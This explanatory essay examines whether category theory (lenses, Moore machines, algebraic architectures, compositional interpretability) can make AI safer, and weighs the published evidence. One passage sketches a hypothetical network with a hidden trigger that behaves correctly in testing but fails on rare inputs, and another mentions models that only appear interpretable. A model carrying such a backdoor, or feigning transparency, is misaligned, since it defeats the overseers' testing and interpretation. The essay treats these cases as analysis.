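# How the compositional mathematics of learning and control is meant to make AI safer

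## Categorical cybernetics and what a theory of change must show

Categorical cybernetics is a young field of applied mathematics that uses category theory, the mathematical study of how processes combine, to describe systems that act on their surroundings, receive feedback and adjust. Examples include thermostats and neural networks in training. Jules Hedges, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, proposed the field and its name in a 2019 blog post. He later co-founded the CyberCat Institute to research it. In the institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022), he still defined cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems, and categorical cybernetics as the application of category theory to it. By his account, the original cybernetics movement went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, claimed too much and fell apart.

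Some practitioners in the field, and some funders, have since made the larger claim that this mathematics can make artificial intelligence safer. That claim is only as plausible as the many steps between a definition in category theory and a prevented accident.

### What a theory of change has to show

Charities and research funders call such a chain of steps a theory of change, meaning an account of how a piece of work should lead to a result in the world. One online survey of AI safety research gives a theory of change for each agenda it covers. In its entry *Natural abstractions*, on how minds and machines form concepts, the theory is to work out which concepts structure a system's understanding, then use them to inspect the system's safety properties or to direct its search toward what users value. A great deal has to go right for this to work.

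The chain can be split into four links. The first is a *result*, meaning a theorem or method that does what its makers claim under stated assumptions. The second is *transfer*, which requires real AI systems to satisfy those assumptions or come close enough. The third is *adoption* by people who can act on the result, who for the most capable models are engineers at a few companies and the officials who regulate them. The fourth is *effect*, meaning that risk ends up lower than it would have been anyway. This can fail even after full adoption, since engineers might have found the same remedy by trial and error, or the result might also have made the systems more powerful. The probabilities multiply along the chain, so if each link had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen.

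Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the attempt to define mathematically what agents and their goals are), has published its own theory of change in *How theory can help AI safety*. Its researchers concede that it is hard to see how a category theory paper would change the code a programmer at OpenAI writes. They argue from the history of science that theory also helps indirectly.

Dovetail's researchers expect agent foundations to help less directly than Newton's mechanics, which let him calculate tides and ballistic trajectories. They think it is more likely to provide something like a proof of concept. E = mc² showed that matter contains energy and gave physicists a reason to keep studying radioactivity, although it did not show how to release that energy. The counterpart in AI would be a mathematical description of a corrigible architecture, a design for a system that accepts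 correction from people. Theory can also show that a project is impractical. Meteorologists can combine the theorems of chaos theory with observations of what kind of dynamical system the weather is, calculate how fast forecast errors grow, and conclude that nobody should try to predict the weather a month ahead. In this example, the theorems are the result, the observations establish the transfer by showing that the theorems apply to the weather, and adoption consists of forecasters not attempting month-ahead predictions.

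The group mostly expects to prove theorems about qualitative behaviour. Programmers already rely on such theorems when they avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of its input, without calculating how many seconds it would take. Dovetail's researchers hope to start from reasonable assumptions about an agent's environment or values and prove that certain kinds of outcome become exponentially unlikely. They also imagine finding a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that yields corrigible agents with some probability above zero. Later work would put a lower bound on that probability and turn the result into advice on how to write training code.

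The bound matters because a probability above zero could still be one in a trillion. Transferring the theorem to real systems looks like the harder problem, though. A theorem about cubic running time applies directly to the engineer's own program, but a theorem about an idealised agent applies to a trained network only if the network meets the assumptions, and Dovetail's researchers do not explain how anyone would check that. They also do not compare the outcome with what would happen without the theorem. Their historical cases are all successes, so readers cannot tell how often a theory of this kind fails to reorient anyone.

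### Composition and the lens

Category theory starts from objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow. Combining three arrows in a chain gives the same result whichever pair is combined first, and every object has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is combined with unchanged. Functions are a familiar example, since "double it" followed by "add one" is again a function. In most of the applications here, arrows can also run side by side, so one can draw a system as boxes and wires and read the drawing as exact mathematics.

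A description or property of a system is *compositional* when one can work it out for the whole from the parts and the way they join. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason for wanting compositionality, which is that one can analyse a complex system through smaller parts that are easier to understand.

Ordinary functions run in one direction. Learning needs two, because a prediction goes out and a correction comes back, and the lens is the kind of arrow that carries both. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, define it as a pair of maps. The forward map f takes an input a to an output f(a). The backward map f* takes the original input a together with a response b′ to the output, and gives a response a′ for whatever supplied the input. To compose f with a second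 lens g, one runs f and then g. On the way back g's backward map acts first, so the whole returns

a′ = f*(a, g*(f(a), c′)),

where c′ is the response that arrives at the far end.

In a very small learning system, for example, the model multiplies its input x by an adjustable number p, its parameter. If p is 2 and x is 3, the model outputs 2 × 3 = 6 on the forward pass. The next lens computes the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. Here the loss is half the squared error, so if the right answer is 10, it is ½(6 − 10)² = 8.

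On the way back, the loss lens returns the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is 6 − 10 = −4. The model's backward map turns that into one slope for each of the two numbers it multiplied. The slope for p is −4 × 3 = −12, and for x it is −4 × 2 = −8. The negative slope, or gradient, for p means the loss falls as p rises. Another lens, gradient descent, is attached to the parameter and subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the parameter becomes 2 − 0.1 × (−12) = 3.2. The model now outputs 9.6, and the loss has dropped from 8 to 0.08.

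The −8 lets layers join, even though nobody wants to alter the input. Suppose the 3 came from an earlier layer that multiplied an input of 1 by a parameter of 3. That layer's backward map takes the −8 and gives 1 × (−8) = −8 as the gradient for its parameter, which matches what calculus gives for the two layers together. Backpropagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks, repeats this procedure through every layer.

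Engineers were doing this long before anyone spoke of lenses, so it is fair to ask what the new description adds. In *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) proved that gradient descent, for a fixed step size and a suitable error function, turns parametrised functions into update rules in a way that respects composition: joining two models and then deriving the update rule gives the same result as deriving a rule for each and joining the rules. Cruttwell and colleagues used lenses to extend this treatment to more elaborate common optimisers, several loss functions, and learning in Boolean circuits, which have no slopes in the ordinary sense. They also wrote a proof-of-concept Python library and trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with accuracy on par with the same model in the mainstream library Keras. These results are good evidence that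 the description is right, but not that a network built this way learns better or more safely than the same network built conventionally.

The description fits bad training just as well as good training. At a learning rate of 0.3, the parameter in the example jumps from 2 to 5.6 and the output from 6 to 16.8, which is further from the target of 10, and each later step moves it further away. Only one number in the chain of lenses has changed. Ruling out this failure requires a separate argument, in this case that the rate must stay below 2/9, which composition alone does not provide.

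### Moore machines

Lenses also describe systems that change over time. A Moore machine has a set S of states, a set I of inputs and a set O of outputs. Its *view* map S → O gives the output for the current state, and its *update* map S × I → S gives the next state from the current state and an input.

A thermostat is an example of a Moore machine. Its state is "on" or "off", and the view map sends that state to the heater. Its input is a temperature, and the update map switches the state to "on" below 18 degrees, to "off" above 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. These two maps fit the definition of a lens. The view map runs forward, from state to output, and the update map runs backward, taking the original state and a response from outside and returning a state. A Moore machine is therefore a lens with states on both of its inner wires, which is how Niu and Spivak present it in their textbook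 *Polynomial Functors* (2023).

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, show that the wiring diagram, which records which output feeds which input, is a lens too, so connecting machines is another case of composition. They also point out that if the definition is loosened so that the update map gives a probability distribution over next states, the machine becomes a partially observable Markov process. This is a standard model of an uncertain environment that shows only part of its state.

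The room that the thermostat heats is also a Moore machine. Its state is its temperature, which it outputs, and its update adds a degree when the heater is on and subtracts one when it is off. If the two are wired together, start at 17 degrees with the heater off, and update in step, the temperature settles into a cycle between 16 and 23. The overshoot past both thresholds comes from the one-step delay in each direction. It isn't written into either part, but anyone can work it out from the two parts and their wiring.

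However, a system can lack good properties that its parts have. Suppose a machine's state is a number, which it also outputs, and each update halves that number and adds the input. If the machine starts at 1 and its input stays at zero, its state shrinks towards zero, going from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If two of these machines each take the other's output as input and both start at 1, their states grow without limit, going from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. The pair's behaviour is still compositional, but the pair lacks the stability that each machine has alone. For this reason, some researchers attach to each machine a checkable guarantee that rests on stated assumptions about its inputs.

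### The founding paper

A Moore machine does not include a controller. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework that adds one. Hedges was one of the paper's four authors, all then in the same group at Strathclyde. The framework's basic object is the parametrised optic. An optic is a generalised lens whose backward map uses whatever the forward map saved, which may be less than the whole input. A parametrised optic has a second pair of wires, drawn at right angles to the first, through which a controller sets how the process behaves and receives feedback on the result.

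The learning step above has this shape. The input 3 and the target 10 belong to the environment. Gradient descent, itself a lens, was the controller: the parameter 2 went in through its wires and the gradient −12 came out of them. The same shape fits a game, where a player supplies a move and gets back a payoff. The authors used it to rebuild open games, which are descriptions of strategic decisions that can be joined into larger ones.

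They acknowledged that the bare structure of parametrised optics contains no account of what a controller does with its feedback, a mechanism they called central to cybernetics. They supplied it with gradient descent for neural networks and with selection relations for games, which specify the moves each player counts as good in each situation. In both cases the modeller puts the objective in by hand, and the framework keeps track of how it interacts with everything else.

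According to a footnote in the paper, agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. This matters for everything people later hoped to do with the framework. The mathematics reflects the point, because a parametrised process is an ordinary process with its wires arranged differently, and the same process can be arranged in several ways. The paper does not discuss safety. Its worked examples are a pair of neural networks that train against each other and variations on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

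Smithe (2021) had come to a similar idea from neuroscience a few months earlier. In *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, he defined a cybernetic system and applied the definition to computational models of the brain as well as to machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) lists game theory, deep learning, Bayesian inference and software servers among the field's subjects.

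### The 2021 summit

In May 2021, the month the founding paper came out, category theorists and AI safety researchers met for a summit called Finding the Right Abstractions. It grew out of exchanges between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, and the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory. David Spivak of Topos organised it with the safety researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, gave $50,000 (Spivak 2021, *Cultivating Strategies*). The participants met online on six mornings over three weeks.

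The organisers of Topos Institute's 2021 summit, *Finding the Right Abstractions*, describe a "hammer and nail situation" on its web page. Category theorists had tools for building and layering abstractions and were looking for important problems, while many safety researchers felt they lacked good abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimisation. *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, by the summit's recorder Joseph Hirsh, himself a category theorist, lists the questions each group brought. Safety researchers asked how to control the existential risk from AI and how to prove causal relationships from statistical data alone. The category theorists' questions included "What is control?", "What is a thing?" and "What makes something alive?"

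Some of the talks did contain mathematics. Garrabrant presented finite factored sets, which recover much of the standard theory of causal inference without taking the variables as given. Spivak said that polynomial functors can describe both interacting dynamical systems and deep learning by gradient descent. He also admitted that his attempt to formalise how living things acquire strategies still lacked an essential feature, an account of what drives them to do so.

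Hirsh judged the summit very successful at bringing the communities together, but his account of the conversations is less positive. A safety researcher would repeatedly pose a problem, and someone, often a category theorist, would question the concept it relied on. For example, a safety researcher says that we want to control AI to reduce existential risk, and someone replies by asking whether a thermostat controls the room it heats or the room controls the thermostat.

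The question is a serious one, because the two Moore machines are wired so that each feeds the other. Whoever draws the diagram has to decide which one to call the controller, much as Capucci and colleagues remarked about agency. But the question doesn't help somebody who has an AI system to contain. Hirsh sympathized philosophically with the category theorists, yet he reports that in most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard them make no explicit attempt to move from questioning the concepts to providing tools.

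Hirsh compared the problem to the one mathematicians faced with sets. Russell's paradox showed that not every definition can make a set, so they dropped that assumption and wrote down which ways of building sets they would allow. Hirsh suggested doing the same for control, truth and intelligence, by giving up the universal notion of each and finding the structure that does its job. He proposed a second summit, *Testing the Right Abstractions*, where both sides would apply the abstractions and find out "whether any of them are good for the job". In terms of the four links, this would test transfer. He names no joint theorem or project that came out of the meeting, but that is only weak evidence that there was none, because he had agreed to leave private conversations out.

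Several of the same people later worked together. David Dalrymple, who had recorded an introductory conversation for the summit about where category theory might serve AI safety, became director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), as the mathematician John Baez describes in his post *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025). *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists Myers, Spivak and Sophie Libkind, all speakers in 2021, on one of the programme's projects. Baez, another of the speakers, wrote in March 2026 that most people working on AI safety and category theory were involved in the programme, whose budget he put at £59 million. He was replying to a user called Moby-Dick (2026) in the forum thread *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*. It is hard to know whether the summit caused any of this, since the field is small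 and its members might well have found one another anyway.

### Four routes to safer AI

Proponents argue that this mathematics can make AI safer by four routes. The architecture route is to choose a network's structure before training so that people can understand its workings, or so that some of its preferences stay fixed whatever it learns. The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) proposes the latter. The world-model route, which Safeguarded AI has pursued, is to write an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which an AI system will operate, built from smaller descriptions, and to check the system's output against it before anyone acts on that output. The agency route is to look for a formal definition of an agent, so that researchers can recognise agents when they appear and prove things about them. The governance route, which the CyberCat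 Institute has made its mission, is to use the mathematics of games and feedback to design the institutions and rules under which learning systems make decisions.

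## Architectures meant to be interpretable by construction

Most people who try to understand a neural network start after training, when the model works but contains billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. They test its internal signals, disturb its inputs, or study a simpler model fitted to part of it. The architecture route aims to design a model, before training, that is *interpretable by construction*, meaning that people can follow its workings whatever numbers training produces.

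*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that are interpretable by construction from models explained afterwards, according to whether the computation has to pass through the understandable part. If it does, changing that part changes the output. A linear regression meets this test because the weight on each input is both the explanation and part of the calculation. A tool attached to a finished model does not, because the model computes its output without it.

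Tools that interpret a model from outside can be wrong about it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal signals. A probe can show that the network contains some information without showing that the network uses it. Researchers get firmer evidence by altering an internal signal and observing the effect on the output. But Gao and colleagues point out that such findings are very fine-grained and hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Category theorists are interested in this problem because compositional methods are supposed to be good at combining parts into a whole.

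The label is broad, however. Gao and colleagues also apply it to mixture-of-experts models, which route each input to a few of many sub-networks, because one can trace which sub-networks handled an input. This does not show what those sub-networks did with the input.

### The argument

Put together from what its proponents claim, the case for building safer AI this way has five premises.

1. Designers can give a network an algebraic structure that they know exactly before training.
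2. The structure limits what the network can compute, whatever it learns.
3. Those limits tell people something that matters for safety.
4. Networks with such a structure can match the strongest ordinary ones.
5. Developers would then choose to build them.

Under the four links, a known structure and the limits that follow from it would be results. Relevance to safety and competitive performance belong to transfer, and the developers' choice is adoption. The list does not cover effect, the remaining link, which would require someone to act on what they learned from the structure in a case where other methods would have missed the problem.

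### Writing an architecture as algebra

Engineers describe neural networks in two ways, by stating constraints the network should satisfy or by writing out the operations it performs. In their position paper *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) say they think earlier frameworks did only one of these well, and they propose category theory as a single language for both.

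The best-known success on the constraint side is geometric deep learning, in which designers build symmetries into a network's layers. For example, a layer with four weights might turn a two-pixel image (x, y) into the pair (ax + by, cx + dy). If swapping the pixels should only swap the outputs, then the output for (y, x), which is (ay + bx, cy + dx), must equal (cx + dy, ax + by) for every image. This requires a = d and b = c, which leaves two weights. Every setting of those two weights preserves the symmetry, so training can't break it. The same reasoning, applied to sliding a picture sideways, yields the convolutional layers that engineers use in image recognition.

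This property is guaranteed by construction, and it can help prevent harm. The paper notes that designers can already use invariance to stop a network from drawing on a protected characteristic such as a person's ethnicity.

Symmetries can be undone, though, and much of what a program does to its data cannot. Putting a new item at the front of a list changes the list for good. The authors therefore generalise from symmetries to algebras, in a sense that takes a moment to define. A list of items from a set A is either empty or consists of one item joined to a shorter list, and they write this pattern as 1 + A × X. An algebra for the pattern is any set X together with a starting value r₀ in X and a rule r₁ that takes an item and a value in X and returns a new value in X. A function f from lists to X respects the pattern when

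f(empty) = r₀

f(h joined to t) = r₁(h, f(t)),

where h is the first item and t is the rest of the list. Programmers call such a function a fold. For each choice of r₀ and r₁ there is exactly one of them.

A fold becomes a recurrent neural network when the values in X are vectors of numbers and the rule r₁ depends on adjustable parameters that are the same at every step. Such a network goes through a sequence one item at a time and carries a running state. Engineers ordinarily add the reuse of parameters by hand, but here it follows from the algebra, which requires a way to copy and discard them. Training adjusts the parameters by the lens-shaped learning step described earlier. The same construction applied to trees gives recursive networks, and other patterns give machines that take inputs and return outputs indefinitely.

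So designers can know a network's algebraic structure exactly, at least for these families, even when nobody understands the network. Self-attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models, is one of the framework's examples of a symmetric layer, since shuffling its inputs shuffles its outputs in the same way. Knowing about this symmetry has not helped anyone work out why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

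The main text of the paper derives known architectures and reports no newly trained networks. Its claims about safety concern the future. The authors hope designers will one day be able to specify what kinds of argument a network may use to reach a conclusion, and they call their programme "the right path to AI compliance and safety".

### Two networks with the same structure

Consider lists of whole numbers, and a recurrent network with a single parameter p. It starts from r₀ = 0, and its rule is

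r₁(h, s) = h + s − 2p⌊(h + s)/2⌋,

where s is the current state and the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 0, the last term vanishes and the network adds up the list. If p is 1, the rule returns what remains of h + s after division by 2, so the network computes parity: 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. A fold works from the back of the list, so on the list 3, 5, 2 the state goes through 0, 2, 7, 10 in the first case and 0, 0, 1, 0 in the second.

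Both networks are folds over the same lists, with the same pattern and the same parameter space, so any statement that follows from this structure is true of both and cannot distinguish them. They differ only in p, which training sets. Gavranović and colleagues suggest that designers could build networks that learn only well-typed functions, meaning functions whose inputs and outputs are always of the declared kind. This would not distinguish sum from parity, because both take a list of whole numbers and return a whole number.

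The problem is worse when the state is large. A fold with unlimited state and an unrestricted readout, the last step that turns the state into an answer, rules out nothing, because the state can be the list itself and the readout can then compute any function of it. Even a state of two numbers allows hidden failures. For example, the state could be a running total and a flag that is set if the number 17 ever appears, with a readout that gives the total if the flag is unset and zero if it is set. This network adds correctly on every list without a 17, and it has the same fold structure as a network that always adds correctly. Safety researchers worry about larger systems of this kind, which behave well in testing but differently when they meet a rare trigger.

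A tighter restriction, such as requiring r₁ to be linear (a fixed multiple of h plus a fixed multiple of s), still lets the network add but stops it from computing parity. It also stops the network from doing most other things. Limiting the size of the state can't rule out parity without also ruling out a running total, because any state with room for the total also has room for parity. A state with two possible values has room for parity but not for the total. A network large enough to be useful will usually also be able to compute many things nobody wants.

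The structure does reduce the work of checking. Suppose the items are single digits and the state can only be 0 or 1. The rule r₁ then has twenty cases, ten digits times two states. Anyone who checks the starting value and those twenty cases knows the answer for every list of any length. Testing whole lists could not practically give the same assurance, since there are ten billion lists of ten digits alone. But this depends on a small, discrete state. The state of a working recurrent network has hundreds or thousands of continuously varying numbers, so its cases cannot be listed, and small errors at each step can build up over a long list.

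The structure therefore replaces a question about the whole network with one about the rule the network repeats. This helps if someone can answer the question about the rule.

### Fixing what the system wants

The CyberCat Institute has proposed building systems with fixed preferences, which would provably act to bring about some states of the world and avoid others. The preferences would be built into the architecture, as symmetry is built into the two-pixel layer. The institute presented this as a first line of defence that would complement supervision and interpretation, and said it had no funding for the project at the time. It said the work would have to begin with the relation between preference, which actions optimise, and loss, which training optimises.

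The institute also named the main weakness, which is that an agent acts on its own picture of the outside world, so the guarantee is only as good as that picture. A thermostat guaranteed to aim for 20 degrees will still overheat the room if its thermometer reads too low. Worse, a learning agent might come to deceive itself, and its behaviour could then go wrong without any change in its preferences. Fixing the preferences by construction therefore shifts much of the safety problem to the accuracy of the learned picture, and guaranteeing that accuracy by construction as well would be a second, larger project.

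### When labels on the parts explain the whole

If the structure doesn't determine what each part computes, someone has to explain the parts and then show that the explanations combine. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines what this would mean. It starts from a *compositional model*, which has four components. The first is a diagram D of boxes and wires. The second is a category S, the syntax, which contains every diagram that can be built from those boxes and wires. The third is a category C, the semantics, which contains actual computations such as matrices or functions. The fourth is a map ⟦·⟧ that assigns each box f its computation ⟦f⟧, so that joining boxes corresponds to combining their computations.

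Any network fits this definition, even one drawn as a single box. The interesting part is what they call a *compositional interpretation*. It needs a vocabulary H of terms that people understand and two ways of assigning them. The map I_S gives each box a label by its place in the diagram, and the map I_C gives each computation a label by what it does. The two have to agree:

I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧.

Suppose a designer labels the box for r₁ in the recurrent network above "adds". If p is 0, someone who studies the box's computation will give it the same label. If p is 1, they will label it "adds and takes the remainder", so the two labels differ and the interpretation fails. This condition detects the error only if someone can recognise what a trained box computes, which is trivial for one line of arithmetic but unsolved for a block of a language model.

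The authors also distinguish two ways an explanation can be right. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness*, an idea they take from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's internal activations on a given distribution of inputs. "Add up the list, then take the remainder" reproduces every output of the parity network. But for the list 3, 5, 2, its intermediate values are 2, 7 and 10, while the network's are 0, 1 and 0, so it describes a different mechanism.

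An interpretation whose labels agree may still be uninformative, because "a mathematical function" is a valid label for every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require *compositional faithfulness*, which means that a box's computation can be reconstructed from its label alone to within a tolerance ε. The error is measured on a chosen set of inputs, which they count as an advantage because it allows precision where precision matters. But this choice can also cause safety problems. For example, "adds" is a perfect label for the network with the trigger if the error is measured only on lists that contain no 17.

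Among the faithful interpretations, they prefer the shortest. They prove that the length of an explanation in bits is at most the sum of the bits needed for the wiring, for the computation in each box, and for translating those computations into human terms. A computer can estimate the first two, but the third depends on the audience. They advise *refining* the diagram, which means redrawing it so that the wiring and boxes together take fewer bits while the model does the same thing. They show that this lowers the bound only if it saves more bits than it adds to the translation.

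Gauderis and colleagues cite work in which compressed networks turned out easier to understand, and they conjecture that most important behaviour of a capable system is understandable to humans. Their formal guarantee does not need this conjecture, but it does assume a way of counting bits under which shorter descriptions are never harder for people to interpret. That assumption takes for granted most of what one would want to find out, which is whether compression makes networks easier to understand.

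The paper contains no experiments on trained networks. Its numerical support is a hand-calculated bit count for a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and sorts pictures by two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. Drawn as one box, the classifier has 256 weights and uses 2,096 bits. Drawn with an animal part and a colour part that share an intermediate box, it has 208 weights and uses 1,824 bits. Removing the colour part's connection to the shared box reduces this to 200 weights and 1,744 bits.

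The paper remarks that the constants matter less than the direction of the change. That holds for the step from 1,824 to 1,744, which removes both weights and a wire. It doesn't hold for the step from 2,096 to 1,824, which saves 48 weights but adds boxes and wires, seven in total. If each of these took 55 bits or more, the single opaque box would have the shorter description. The step to 1,744 preserves the classifier's behaviour only if the eight weights it drops contributed nothing. In a trained network such weights rarely contribute exactly nothing, so somebody has to decide how much change to tolerate.

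The example leaves open whether a search of this kind finds better diagrams for a network that has learned something difficult, and whether people who read the shorter explanation predict the network any better. The framework is also aimed more at explaining finished networks than at designing new ones. In the framework's classification of methods, models that are interpretable by construction are a limiting case, because there is no earlier model to explain. The framework does give designers a target, a model in which every box has a faithful explanation in human terms. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) had already defined such models and, according to Gauderis and colleagues, showed that the definition covers the classic transparent models such as decision trees. People who train networks would have to find out whether much more capable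 models can meet it.

### Networks that researchers have trained

In an ordinary layer, a neural network forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to each, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These functions make it hard to combine several layers into one formula. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with multiplication. Each unit in its χ-net multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, and an extra input fixed at 1 allows terms of lower degree. A network with L such layers is a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ in its inputs, and its coefficients can in principle be derived from the weights without running the network on any data.

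Small χ-nets were trained on SVHN, a set of photographed digits harder to classify than MNIST, and compared with ReLU networks of the same depth.

| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net accuracy | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network accuracy | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The χ-net's accuracy is a modest 1.5 to 2.2 points lower at every depth, though the abstract describes it as equal. A purely linear model, which has the restriction that ruled out parity above, reaches only 23%.

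The χ-net's weights can be reorganised with an algorithm that ranks the internal dimensions by importance. Using this ranking, about 70% of the dimensions could be removed from the three-layer network without losing accuracy. In the first two layers, about 90% of the strength of the interactions involved the added constant, which means that those layers mostly add patterns together. When traced back to the pixels, the most important pattern behind each output looked like the corresponding digit.

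Looking only at the patterns that contribute most can lead to the wrong prediction. Dooms and colleagues give the example of a 3 that looks rather like a 9. The largest positive contribution came from a pattern for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 until 3 came out slightly ahead. All the contributions together fully account for the result, but a person can take in only the leading ones, and would have predicted 9 from those.

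Scaling this up to language models looks partly feasible. Dooms and colleagues cite an earlier finding that transformers with bilinear layers, the kind a χ-net uses, are 6% less sample-efficient, which slightly longer training could offset where data are plentiful. Attention is harder to handle. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called TensorLens that writes an entire transformer as a single fourth-order tensor, a four-dimensional table of numbers. But each new prompt produces a different table, and one table alone is not enough to work out the next. The survey concludes that in this line of work tensors contribute "not efficiency but description".

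The best example of a useful explanation comes from a very small language experiment. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) uses DisCoCirc, a framework that turns a text into a diagram in which each word is a box and the grammar determines how the boxes are wired together. Each box holds either a small quantum circuit, simulated on an ordinary computer, or a small neural network. The task comes from bAbI, a synthetic test of reading comprehension. In its stories, people move between rooms, sometimes picking things up, and the model has to answer questions such as whether Andrew is in the park. Guessing would be right half the time.

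On two of the tests, which used longer stories and synonyms, both kinds of model scored between 0.9 and 0.97 on training data and between 0.7 and 0.8 on test data. Their results differed on a test of systematicity, which concerns recombining familiar parts in new ways. The quantum models scored above 0.6 on a measure that combines training accuracy with the drop at test time. The neural models reached at most 0.5, and the non-linear version did no better than guessing on test data. Both kinds used the same diagrams, so here too the shared structure did not determine how a model would behave. Duneau compared only these models and left other classes to future work, so the results do not show how much accuracy a compositional design loses compared with a transformer.

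Duneau then examined pieces of the diagram for the quantum model that had trouble with longer stories, such as the piece for a single person's move to a single room. The model responded to whether someone had entered the room but was poor at registering who. It had learned something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?". If so, it should fail when the story puts another person in the park, mostly by wrongly answering yes, and the data matched this prediction. Longer stories contain more sentences that put other people in the park, which accounts for the drop in accuracy.

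The architecture route needs this kind of evidence, because work on the parts led to a claim about the whole that could have turned out false. The evidence is weaker than a forecast, since Duneau already knew that the model failed on longer stories and tested the explanation on the same dataset. The failure is also an example of the sum and parity problem in a trained model, because the diagram had a separate wire for Andrew but the model still learned to answer the wrong question.

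Duneau acknowledges that it is unclear how well DisCoCirc would work outside such tasks. The stories use a fragment of English without idioms and require no background knowledge, and question answering in general is unlikely to be compositional. Legal documents, logical puzzles and formal languages look more promising.

### The company building on the theory

Symbolica, the company where Gavranović and Lessard worked when they wrote their position paper, is the natural place to look for a large categorical network. By the CyberCat Institute's account, it raised a large investment round soon afterwards, largely on applications of those ideas. A comment on its behalf in the forum thread *Any thoughts on Symbolica?* described the goal as models that find more robust, "interpretable and verifiable" patterns in data. Its founder, George Morgan, told VentureBeat, "We're not building a model", although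 the company would eventually sell one. It was mainly concerned with a general description of how to generate architectures.

Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic* describes a proprietary categorical architecture for writing provably correct programs, but adds that the problem remains unsolved and "success is not guaranteed". The results Symbolica published in early 2026 are instead for Agentica, a framework that lets a language model write and run code as it works. Using Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, Symbolica reported scores of 85.28% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and 36.08% on those of its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Symbolica's *Intelligence, Redefined* credits types and composition, two basic ideas of category theory, for Agentica's ability to work with any model. The scores may well support composing software in this way, but they don't show whether a categorical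 network can learn as well as a transformer, or whether anyone could understand it.

### The largest test of the trade-off

Networks that don't use category theory provide better evidence on whether built-in interpretability has to reduce performance. Gao and colleagues identify reduced expressive power as a recurring drawback. For example, they report that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace fixed activation functions with learned curves that a person can plot, often perform worse than standard layers as they grow.

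Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, in February 2026. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs claims that the model can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. The mechanism is a layer between the transformer and the output that expresses each candidate token's score as an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, and from an unlabelled remainder.

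Madsen and colleagues, the Guide Labs team, report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had two to sixteen times as much training compute. Because the compute differs so much, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of less compute. They tested the constraint more cleanly by training a series of smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of compute. The concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale, and their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. These are the developer's own figures, but the comparison is well designed, and it undermines the old assumption that a transparent model must fall further behind the larger it gets.

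The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the team expects this to fall below 1% at the size of the largest models, so the layer adds little overhead. But most of the other 96% are in an ordinary transformer, which decides which concepts to activate and is as hard to interpret as any other. A participant in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* objected that training the labelled layer to look right could make a model appear interpretable while its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This seems too strong, because the scores are sums over the concepts, so deleting a concept changes the sum. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes using this to suppress the concepts behind harmful outputs such as instructions for explosives. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because the transformer could reach a decision by any route and then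 express it in whichever concepts reproduce it.

### Whether developers would switch

Some of the researchers involved are close to the people who would have to act on this work. The categorical deep learning paper has six authors, four of whom worked at Google DeepMind, and the compositional interpretability paper has five, one of whom works at the UK AI Security Institute. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mahadevan gave a tutorial on transformers built from category theory, *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers* (Mahadevan, 2026), under the heading of trustworthy foundation models. These are signs of interest, which takes much less commitment than training a model.

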